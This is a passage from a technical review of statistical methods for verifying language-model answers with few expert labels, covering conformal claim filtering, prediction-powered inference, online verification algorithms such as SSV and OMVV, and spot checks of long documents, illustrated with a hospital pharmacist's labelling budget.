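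αj(n + 1) / (m(n₀ + 1)).

In the three-band example, 60 of the pharmacist's 200 answers were wrong, which gives an estimate of about 2,970 wrong answers among the other 9,800. Accepting 5,000 of the 9,800 with at most 5% wrong means accepting at most 250 wrong answers, so the 5,000th smallest p-value must be at most 250/2,970, or about 0.084.

Huang and colleagues prove that the average share of wrong outputs among those accepted is at most the target α if the calibration and new outputs are drawn independently from the same distribution. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, Qwen3-32B answered 33% of questions wrongly. With 1,000 calibration questions and a 10% target, their method accepted 38% of the model's answers, including about half of the correct ones. Of the accepted answers, 9.9% were wrong.

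They also varied the number of mistakes in the calibration set. With 10, the share of wrong outputs stayed near or below the target on average, but both that share and the number of correct outputs accepted varied widely between runs. With 50, both were much steadier, and the method accepted somewhat more correct outputs. Increasing the number to 100 brought a smaller improvement. If 5% of outputs are wrong, finding 10, 50 or 100 mistakes requires labelling the outputs for about 200, 1,000 or 2,000 random queries, respectively. The pharmacist could label only enough to find about 10 mistakes, so the results could vary widely.

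When the calibration set contains no mistakes, the method's p-values are random numbers unrelated to the scores. With a 5% target, the method then accepts every output if at least 19 have been checked. If a model is wrong 10% of the time, 19 random checks will find no error in 14% of cases, and the method will accept all the model's answers even though their error rate is twice the target. The theorem still holds because it averages these cases with others in which the method accepts fewer outputs. Huang and colleagues tested the method on programming problems with a 1% target. In runs where the 100 calibration problems contained no mistakes, it accepted every output, and 1.56% of them were wrong.

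### Filtering claims with 30 calibration questions

Claim filtering splits an answer into claims, scores each one, and deletes those below a threshold. This keeps the rest of an answer usable when one claim is doubtful. The usual aim is for every remaining claim to be supported on a chosen share of questions.

*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, October 2026) tested this on a system that decides whether to search again before it answers, up to a total of three searches. A claim scores high if it resembles a retrieved passage that itself resembles the search query. For each calibration question, V is the highest score of any unsupported claim, or minus infinity if every claim is supported. A threshold above V removes every unsupported claim from that answer, so the conformal threshold is the k-th lowest V, with k given by the same formula as before.

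Here each calibration example is a question, and questions whose answers contain no errors also count, so a 95% target needs only 19 questions in total. But someone must label every claim in each answer. The guarantee is also weaker because it covers all answers, including the many that needed no filtering.

With 30 calibration questions and a 95% target, (30 + 1) × 0.95 is 29.45, which rounds up to 30. The threshold is therefore the highest of the 30 values, so a single unsupported claim with an unusually high score can determine how much of every future answer is kept. The table shows the average percentage of claims kept in GPT-6 Luna's answers.

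| Target | Value used, out of 30 | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25th | 92.6 | 63.0 | 98.2 |
| 85% | 27th | 74.0 | 46.6 | 82.5 |
| 90% | 28th | 62.3 | 36.0 | 69.7 |
| 92.5% | 29th | 49.1 | 23.7 | 58.3 |
| 95% | 30th | 23.6 | 10.7 | 43.2 |

Moving from the 29th value to the 30th removed about half of the remaining claims on HotpotQA and Natural Questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of claims remaining also fell by about half, from 52.6% to 27.1% on HotpotQA and from 24.7% to 11.8% on Natural Questions. With 100 calibration questions, a 95% target would use the 96th value, and no single claim could move the threshold that far.

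At the 95% target, filtering removed every claim from 83% of GPT-6 Luna's answers on Natural Questions. An empty answer counts as fully supported, which makes the target much easier to meet. Among the answers with claims left, 89% were fully supported, compared with 65% before filtering, so a user who sees only those answers should not expect 95%.

The same model wrote the answers and labelled whether their claims had support. The guarantee therefore covers agreement with those labels, which may miss the errors the model tends to make. Rehman and Yeh also drew all 100 calibration and test splits from the same 60 questions, so the averages look more precise than they are.

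### Estimating an error rate from many judge labels

Once the library has chosen a threshold, it needs to estimate how many errors remain. The pharmacist's labels alone give an imprecise estimate. An automatic judge can label all 10,000 answers, but it makes the systematic errors described in the section on retrieval. Prediction-powered inference combines both sets of labels, using the pharmacist's to measure the judge's bias.

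Suppose the judge flags errors in 20% of the answers. On the 200 answers that the pharmacist also checked, it flags 40 errors and she finds 30. The judge's rate on these 200 is five percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 20% − 5% = 15%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write the estimator as

θ̂ = p̂ − (1/m) Σ(Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ).

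Here p̂ is the judge's error rate on the n answers that only the judge has labelled, and the sum runs over the m answers that both have labelled. Yⱼ is 1 if the pharmacist finds an error and 0 otherwise, and Ŷⱼ is the judge's verdict. If the m answers are a random sample, the estimate is right on average however bad the judge is. Its variance is

p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m,

where p is the judge's long-run error rate, d is the share of answers on which the two disagree, and b is the judge's bias. With thousands of judge labels, the first term is tiny. The second depends on disagreement, so a judge can have no net bias and still be of little use, because its false alarms and missed errors cancel in the average but both count in d.

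In the example, suppose the judge wrongly flagged 14 correct answers and missed 4 of the 30 errors. Then d is 18/200, or 9%, and b is 5%. With n = 9,800, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval is 15% ± 4.2 points. The pharmacist's labels alone would give 15% ± 4.9 points, so adding the judge's labels narrows the interval about as much as 80 more labels from the pharmacist would.

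A tuned version, PPI++, does better by choosing how far to trust the judge. It starts from the pharmacist's own rate, Ȳ, and adjusts it by a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's rates on the two sets of answers:

θ̂ = Ȳ + λ(p̂ − p̂ₘ),

where p̂ₘ is the judge's rate on the m shared answers. Setting λ to 1 gives the ordinary estimator, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best λ in this example is 0.61, which narrows the interval to ±3.6 and makes the 200 labels worth about 385.

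An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, uses the judge's two flip rates. If the judge catches a share c of real errors and wrongly flags a share f of correct answers, the true rate is

θ = (p − f)/(c − f).

In the example, c is 26/30 and f is 14/170, which again gives 15%. The formula divides by c − f, which is 0.78 here. When a judge barely separates errors from correct answers, c − f is close to zero, and small sampling errors cause large errors in the estimate.

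The next table adds a weaker judge that also flags 40 of the 200 answers as errors, but 30 of those 40 are correct, and it misses 20 of the 30 actual errors. The figures are the half-widths of 95% intervals, in percentage points.

| Method | Judge wrong on 18 of 200 | Judge wrong on 50 of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist's labels alone | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| PPI++ | 3.6 | 4.9 |
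| Rogan–Gladen | 5.1 | 35 |

To find the error rate after filtering, the pharmacist would label a random sample of the accepted answers, and the library would apply the same formulas to accepted answers only.

### When the correction helps little

The ordinary prediction-powered estimate improves on an estimate from the oracle's labels alone only if the judge disagrees with the oracle on less than roughly θ(1 − θ) of outputs, where θ is the fraction of answers that are wrong. The correction is therefore least useful for accurate models. When 15% of answers are wrong, the limit is about 13%, but when 2% are wrong, it is about 2%, so even a judge that is right 97% of the time would make the estimate worse.

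Chen and colleagues compared the estimators in simulations with 2,000 outputs, 20 to 200 human labels, and judges that were right 60% to 80% of the time. PPI++ typically gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than ordinary prediction-powered inference did. When the judge was right 60% of the time, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals.

They then used human votes on which of two chatbots gave the better reply, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and between 41 and 49 human labels per comparison. PPI++ gave 90% intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide, compared with 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. The paper doesn't report intervals from the human labels alone, but by the usual formula they would have been at most 0.26 wide. The judges therefore seem to have added little or nothing, which is plausible because c − f was only between 0.14 and 0.46.

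Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that PPI++ handles such judges by reverting to the labelled average. The best λ approaches zero as c − f does, dropping from 0.61 to 0.12 in the example above. The estimate remains valid, but the judge adds almost nothing to it.

A more serious failure occurs when an operator measures a judge's flip rates on one language model's answers and reuses them for another's to avoid labelling a second set. Fiedler tested this by comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but with Mistral Large as judge and shared flip rates, Rogan–Gladen estimated that it was 33 points less accurate (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, with c − f at 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's, and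 the shared rates did not account for this difference.

PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, with an interval from 6 to 24 that also missed the true value. On mathematics questions, where the judge was better and the two models were almost equally accurate, the PPI++ interval did contain the true difference. The judge's uncorrected labels put Gemma clearly behind on both subjects, so using no correction was no safer. Fiedler recommends reporting c − f for each model, with its uncertainty, before trusting any corrected estimate. The library therefore needs fresh labels from the pharmacist for each new language model, even if the judge stays the same.

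With very few labels, accepting a little bias can make an estimate more accurate. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the error rate and the judge's flip rates together by maximum likelihood, restricting each flip rate to a range computed from the labelled outputs. The ranges are 75% credible intervals, so they will often exclude the true rate and bias the result, but they prevent implausible flip rates from distorting it. Shen and colleagues report a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than comparable methods. A version that treats outputs separately according to the judge's confidence had an error up to about 30% lower than the strongest alternative, with the largest gains when labels were scarcest. The mean squared error of an unbiased estimate is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a 30% reduction would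 make the estimate from the pharmacist's 200 labels about as accurate as an unbiased one from 290.

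## Experiments on choosing which outputs to send to the oracle

The library sets its conformal thresholds once, and their guarantee fails if later answers differ from the labelled ones. In practice, answers arrive one at a time and the questions change. The library can accept each answer, reject it, or send it to the pharmacist and follow her verdict. Each check also gives the library a label it can use to adjust its thresholds.

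### Two thresholds for a calibrated score

Kiyani and colleagues start with a simple case in which outputs come from a fixed distribution and the detector's score w is calibrated, so a share w of the outputs with that score is correct. They look for the policy that minimises

(share of outputs sent to the oracle) + λ₁ × (false acceptance rate) + λ₂ × (false rejection rate).

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how many extra oracle queries are worth making to reduce errors. With λ₁ = 2, it is worth sending up to another 10% of outputs to the oracle to cut the false acceptance rate by 5 percentage points.

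The best action for an output depends only on its score w. Querying the oracle has a loss of 1. Accepting the output has an expected loss of (λ₁/π₀)(1 − w), and rejecting it has an expected loss of (λ₂/π₁)w, where π₀ and π₁ are the shares of all outputs that are incorrect and correct. When half the outputs are incorrect and λ₁ and λ₂ are both 2, these losses are 4(1 − w) and 4w. The best policy chooses the action with the lowest expected loss, so it rejects outputs with scores below 0.25, accepts those with scores above 0.75, and queries the oracle for scores in between.

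In general, the lower threshold is π₁/λ₂ and the upper one is 1 − π₀/λ₁. If the lower threshold is above the upper one, as it is here when both weights are below 1, querying is never worthwhile. If only 10% of outputs are incorrect and both weights are still 2, the thresholds are 0.45 and 0.95. The pharmacist would then check an answer with a 90% chance of being correct, because incorrect answers are so rare that accepting one raises the false acceptance rate a lot.

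A calibrated detector is still useless if it gives every output the same score. When half the outputs are correct, that score is 0.5, and with both weights at 2 the best policy sends everything to the oracle. Another calibrated detector might give half the outputs 0.95 and the other half 0.05. The library could then accept the first half and reject the second without querying the oracle, and both error rates would be 5%. Kiyani and colleagues use "sharpness" to mean how often the scores are close to 0 or 1.

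### Adjusting the thresholds as labels arrive

Their algorithm, Selective Strong Verification (SSV), keeps the two thresholds but does not require a calibrated score or a fixed distribution. The operator chooses target rates for false acceptance (α) and false rejection (β). SSV queries the oracle about every output that scores between the thresholds and about a small random share of the rest.

Only outputs that the oracle finds incorrect move the accept threshold. It rises by η(1 − α)/q if the output scored above it and falls by ηα/q if the output scored below it. η is a step size, and q is the probability that SSV queries the oracle about an output in that score range, which is 1 between the thresholds. With α = 5% and q = 1, one rise of 0.95η cancels 19 falls of 0.05η, so the threshold settles where one in 20 incorrect outputs scores above it. Correct outputs move the reject threshold by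 the same rule with the directions reversed, and SSV never lets the two thresholds cross.

Dividing by q corrects for the oracle seeing only some of the accepted outputs. Suppose 100 incorrect outputs arrive, 20 above the accept threshold and 80 between the thresholds, and SSV checks 10% of the outputs it would otherwise accept. The oracle sees all of the 80 but only about two of the 20. Without the division, those two raise the accept threshold by 1.9η and the 80 lower it by 4η, so it drops even though 20% of the incorrect outputs already score above it. Dividing by q makes each of the two count ten times, so the threshold rises by 15η overall. Uncorrected, the threshold would settle where about 34% of incorrect outputs scored above it, rather than the target of 5%.

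Without any random checks, the result would be even worse. The oracle would label only outputs that scored between the thresholds. Each incorrect one would lower the accept threshold and each correct one would raise the reject threshold, until the two met. SSV would then accept or reject practically every output without a query, and there would be no labels for measuring how many of those decisions were wrong.

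### What the guarantee allows

Kiyani and colleagues prove that SSV controls both error rates on any stream, even one that depends on the algorithm's earlier decisions. After N incorrect outputs, the false acceptance rate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no higher than α plus

(1 + 2η/q)/(ηN) + √(2 ln(4/δ)/(qN)) + ln(4/δ)/(3qN),

where q is now the smallest random-check probability. The bound on false rejections is the same, with β in place of α and N counting correct outputs.

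The extra terms shrink slowly. Suppose 30% of the library's 10,000 answers are wrong, SSV randomly checks 10% of the answers outside the middle band, and η and δ are both 0.05. The extra terms then add 19 percentage points, so a 5% target guarantees only that the false acceptance rate is at most 24%. If only 5% of the answers are wrong, that limit rises to 58%.

The random checks would also take at least 1,000 queries, five times what the pharmacist can manage. With 200 queries, the library could check at most 2% of the answers at random, even if none fell in the middle band. The guarantee would then weaken to about 50% when 30% of answers are wrong. SSV lets the operator set the error targets but not the total number of queries, which depends on the detector and the stream.

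Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee also covers only the average over all outputs, because SSV uses the score but not the question. The library could meet its target overall while accepting most of the wrong answers about rarely used medicines.

### Results on mathematics and Sudoku

In the first experiment, GPT-4o-mini solved competition problems from the MATH dataset, and another language model, DeepSeek-Chat, scored each solution. GPT-4o acted as the oracle by comparing the final answer with a reference answer. GPT-4o-mini kept trying until SSV accepted a solution or the attempts ran out. This resembles the search for a single correct output that Dughmi and colleagues analyse. In the second experiment, GPT-4o-mini filled in 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles one digit at a time, and a program checked moves against the unique solution.

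With both targets at 5%, the measured error rates ended between 4.3% and 5.4% on Sudoku and on three difficulty levels of MATH, much closer to the target than the theorem guarantees. But the researchers used different step sizes and starting thresholds for different targets and difficulty levels. An operator would probably need some labelled outputs to choose these settings.

The table shows how many queries SSV saved on Sudoku.

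| Method | Puzzles solved | Oracle queries per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle checks every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| SSV, 1% targets | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| SSV, 5% targets | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| SSV, 10% targets | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| SSV, 30% targets | 34.5% | 0.68 |
| Detector alone | 33.6% | 0 |

With 1% targets, SSV made 46% fewer queries and solved almost as many puzzles. The oracle's own result is low because it can reject a wrong move but can't supply the right one.

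SSV saved less on the hardest MATH problems. It reached 60% accuracy with 2 queries per problem, compared with 63.5% and 2.8 queries when the oracle checked everything. On these problems, DeepSeek-Chat's scores were less sharp and its AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.88 on the easiest ones. The oracle had the reference answers, and an operator who had them would not need a detector. Neither experiment shows how SSV would perform with a human expert who sometimes makes mistakes.

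### Choosing among several detectors

The best detector for easy questions may not be the best for hard ones. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends SSV to a pool of detectors with the OMVV (Online Multi-Verifier Verification) algorithm. For each output, OMVV picks one detector at random, favouring those that have done well so far. Each detector has its own pair of thresholds, which OMVV adjusts using SSV's rule.

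OMVV measures a detector's performance by the loss

λ(s − g)² + (1 − λ)c,

where s is the detector's score, g is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one, and c is the cost of running the detector. A higher loss reduces the chance of picking that detector again. Because OMVV learns g only from a query, and s only for the detector it picked, it divides the squared error by the probability of both events. Hajihashemi and Shen prove that after T outputs, OMVV's expected total loss exceeds that of the best single detector by at most an amount proportional to √T. They also prove a version of SSV's error guarantee. One difference from SSV is that OMVV's random checks don't change the decision, so it still accepts an output that a random check has just shown to be wrong.

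They tested OMVV with two small language models as detectors, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B. They set the detectors' costs at 0.1 and 0.2, respectively, and the oracle's at 1. GPT-4o-mini wrote five candidate answers to each question. Both error targets were 20%. Each baseline ran SSV with one of the two detectors, and the table compares OMVV with whichever baseline had the higher accuracy.

| Dataset | Questions | Accuracy, OMVV | Accuracy, better baseline | False acceptance, OMVV | False acceptance, better baseline | Outputs OMVV sent to the oracle |
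|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 400 | 73.3% | 69.8% | 16.5% | 58.5% | 19.5% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 200 | 85.5% | 75.0% | 18.4% | 55.6% | 24.6% |
| TriviaQA | 400 | 83.3% | 80.5% | 19.9% | 32.5% | 16.5% |
| DeepMind Mathematics (algebra) | 600 | 96.7% | 93.8% | 13.8% | 25.6% | 14.9% |

OMVV was the most accurate method on all four datasets and the only one to meet both error targets. On MATH, it also adapted to difficulty, choosing the cheaper detector 55% of the time for easy problems and 19% for hard ones.

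The test sets are small, though. On TriviaQA, the difference in accuracy comes from 11 of 400 questions, and the margin of error on OMVV's own accuracy is about ±3.7 percentage points. The difference of 21 puzzles on ZebraLogic is more convincing. OMVV makes random choices, so its results would vary between runs, but the tables give no intervals. The baselines weren't stable. The larger detector had a false acceptance rate of 58% in the main MATH test, but between 20% and 36% when Hajihashemi and Shen varied how often the stream switched between easy and hard problems. SSV's guarantee allows such large deviations from the target on streams this short.

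GPT-4o was the oracle on MATH and TriviaQA, so the error rates there measure agreement with GPT-4o. This probably doesn't explain OMVV's advantage, because OMVV also did better on the other two datasets, where programs did the checking.

It is less clear that choosing among detectors produced the gain. OMVV also uses a logistic regression, fitted to the oracle's labels, to combine each detector's score with the share of other candidate answers that agree with the one under review. On MATH, the two detectors gave even incorrect answers an average score of about 0.83, so agreement may have supplied much of the useful information. A fair comparison would also give the single-detector baselines the agreement share, but the published tables don't include such a comparison.

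The cost figures also depend on the assigned prices. A pharmacist's check costs far more than ten times as much as running a small model, so the library would care mainly about the number of queries. OMVV sent more outputs to the oracle than the larger detector did on three of the four datasets, including TriviaQA, where OMVV sent 16.5% and the larger detector sent 14.5%. These are percentages of candidate answers, and a question can have up to five, so OMVV made between 66 and 330 queries for the 400 TriviaQA questions.

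### Consulting a second model

Xue and colleagues also save queries, using a two-stage method that consults a second language model only when the original model's answers show intermediate agreement with one another. To measure that agreement, they sample ten answers from the original model and average an entailment model's estimates of how strongly each answer implies each of the others. In the second stage, they sample ten answers from the second model and measure the agreement between the two sets in the same way.

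The experiments covered 20 pairs of models on three question sets. With Llama-3-70B as the second model, the full method's average AUROC gain reached 0.07 to 0.10. The table shows the share of questions for which the method had to consult the second model to achieve part of that gain.

| Part of the gain | SQuAD | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 48.5% | 43.0% | 39.5% |
| 80% | 62.5% | 53.0% | 52.0% |
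| 95% | 86.5% | 78.5% | 72.0% |

To keep 95% of the gain from consulting the second model, an operator can skip it on only 13.5% to 28% of questions. If the original model has 7 billion parameters and the second has 70 billion, consulting the second on 72% of questions still adds about seven times the compute used for the original sampling. A weaker second model can also help, but some weaker models helped most when the method consulted them on only some questions.

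The method needs labels too. Xue and colleagues chose its thresholds on 400 questions that GPT-4 had labelled, twice the pharmacist's budget. These thresholds worked almost as well on new questions as thresholds chosen using other answers to those same questions, so an operator could perhaps reuse them for similar questions.

A more basic problem is that the two-stage method doesn't send the second model errors that the first model repeats consistently. Tan and colleagues collected errors that a model repeated in all its samples. Most of these would show high agreement, so the method would accept them. SSV's random checks would eventually find some of these errors, but the two-stage method has no random checks. Sending a random share of the consistent answers to the second model would help only where the two models don't make the same mistake.

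### When only the given answers receive feedback

Sometimes there is no separate oracle, and the only labels come from users who rate the answers they receive. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, study a system that either answers or says "I don't know", and gets feedback on whether an answer was right only if it gives that answer. The goal is to keep the share of given answers that are wrong below a target α. Huang and colleagues control the same share, but their method needs a calibration set and a fixed distribution.

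For each question, their algorithm, ExAUL, draws a threshold at random from a grid of 1,000, with higher probabilities for those that have performed well. It answers if the confidence score is at least as high as the threshold. It assigns a loss of 0 to a right answer, λ/(1 + λ) to a wrong one and (1 + λα)/(1 + λ) to an abstention. With α = 5% and a large λ, the loss for abstaining is only slightly higher than the expected loss from answering with a 5% chance of being wrong.

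ExAUL can use one rating to update many thresholds. Suppose an answer has a confidence of 0.80, ExAUL draws a threshold of 0.60 and gives the answer, and the user marks it wrong. Every threshold up to 0.80 would have led to the same answer and rating, so ExAUL updates them all. If it had drawn 0.90, it would have abstained and updated every threshold above 0.80, since they all lead to abstention. Compared with updating only the drawn threshold, this reduces the proven bound on excess loss by a factor of about √1,000, or 32.

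Lee and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds against an adversary who picks each question and its right answer after seeing all the earlier questions and replies, provided the adversary cannot see the threshold drawn for the current question. An adversary who could see it could always choose a question whose wrong answer scored just above it. Drawing thresholds at random protects against this and also provides labels.

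This protection applies to the whole stream, so the wrong answers may all come in one week or concern one subject. It also doesn't ensure that the system stays useful, because an adversary who asks only hard questions can make it abstain most of the time. The bound is loose. If a system with a 5% target answers half of 30,000 questions, the theorem allows up to 19% of its answers to be wrong, at 95% confidence. Errors are judged by the feedback the system receives, so false answers that users approve of don't count.

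A later revision of the paper tests ExAUL with GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B. When an adversarial language model chose 15,000 questions based on the system's past decisions, ExAUL kept the share of wrong answers below its 20% target. The adversary first asked only hard questions, which made the system abstain more often. It then mixed hard questions on which the system was overconfident with easy ones on which it was underconfident. This test is useful, but a prompted language model may be a much weaker adversary than the theorem allows. In another simulation, a model asked 15,000 questions about passages of text. With a 10% target, ExAUL reduced the share of wrong answers to about 11%, from about 19% without abstention.

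A third test shows that a system can meet its overall error target because most questions are easy, while people with hard questions receive far more wrong answers. Lee and colleagues mixed questions from TriviaQA with harder ones from Natural Questions in streams of 60,000 and set a target of at most 10% wrong answers. In total, 7.0% of GPT-5.4's answers were wrong when a fifth of the questions came from the harder set, and 13.8% were wrong when four fifths did. Across these streams, about 5% to 7% of answers were wrong on TriviaQA and 16% to 21% on Natural Questions.

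In the question-answering tests, GPT-5.4-nano gave the feedback, with access to the reference answers. It agreed with human annotators on 91.7% of about 4,300 responses, so its own error rate was higher than the 5% that one of the tests allowed the system. Feedback from the hospital library's users would probably be less accurate, since someone who asks about a drug usually can't tell whether the answer is right.

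### Spot checks of long documents

When a document is long, the pharmacist must approve or reject the whole text after checking only some of its claims. Bańka and Chudziak (*More Claims, Less Evidence*, 2026) calculate how confident a reviewer should be in a document that passes such a check. In their main example, a document with n claims is equally likely to have no errors or exactly two false claims. The reviewer checks b claims at random and passes the document if all of them are true.

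An error-free document always passes. A document with two false claims passes if both are among the n − b unchecked claims, which has probability

q = (n − b)(n − b − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a document that passed is free of errors is 1/(1 + q). For this to be at least 80%, q must be at most 0.25. With 10 claims, (10 − b)(9 − b) must therefore be at most 22.5. This product is 30 after four checks and 20 after five, so the reviewer needs five. With 80 claims, (80 − b)(79 − b) must be at most 1,580. This product is 1,640 after 39 checks and 1,560 after 40, so the reviewer needs 40. For 90% confidence, the reviewer needs to check 7 claims out of 10, or 53 out of 80.

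She has to check about half the claims in a document to reach 80% confidence, however long it is, so her 200 checks would cover only five documents of 80 claims. If she always stopped at five checks, a document with 80 claims would pass more easily than one with 10, but her confidence in a document that passed would fall from 82% to 53%.

Longer documents need more checks because the number of false claims stays at two. If a fifth of the claims in an unreliable document were false, 16 claims in a document of 80 would be false, and six checks would give the same 80% confidence. Long documents with very few errors are the hardest to approve from a sample.

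Bańka and Chudziak simulated these checks with labelled claims from the FEVEROUS and FEVER datasets, and the results matched the formula closely. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test the assumptions, because they built the documents to contain a fixed number of false claims and used the labels as a perfect oracle. If the reviewer overlooked a fifth of the false claims she checked, she would need to check 50 of the 80 claims instead of 40. A perfect reviewer would need to check 60 if the starting probability that a document has no errors were only one in five.

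The model also assumes that the reviewer picks claims at random, but she could use a good detector to find the suspicious ones. If the detector always placed both false claims among the 20 lowest-scoring of 80, checking ten of those 20 at random would give the same confidence as checking 40 of all 80. That reduction depends on the detector's ranking, and she would never check a false claim outside the lowest 20.
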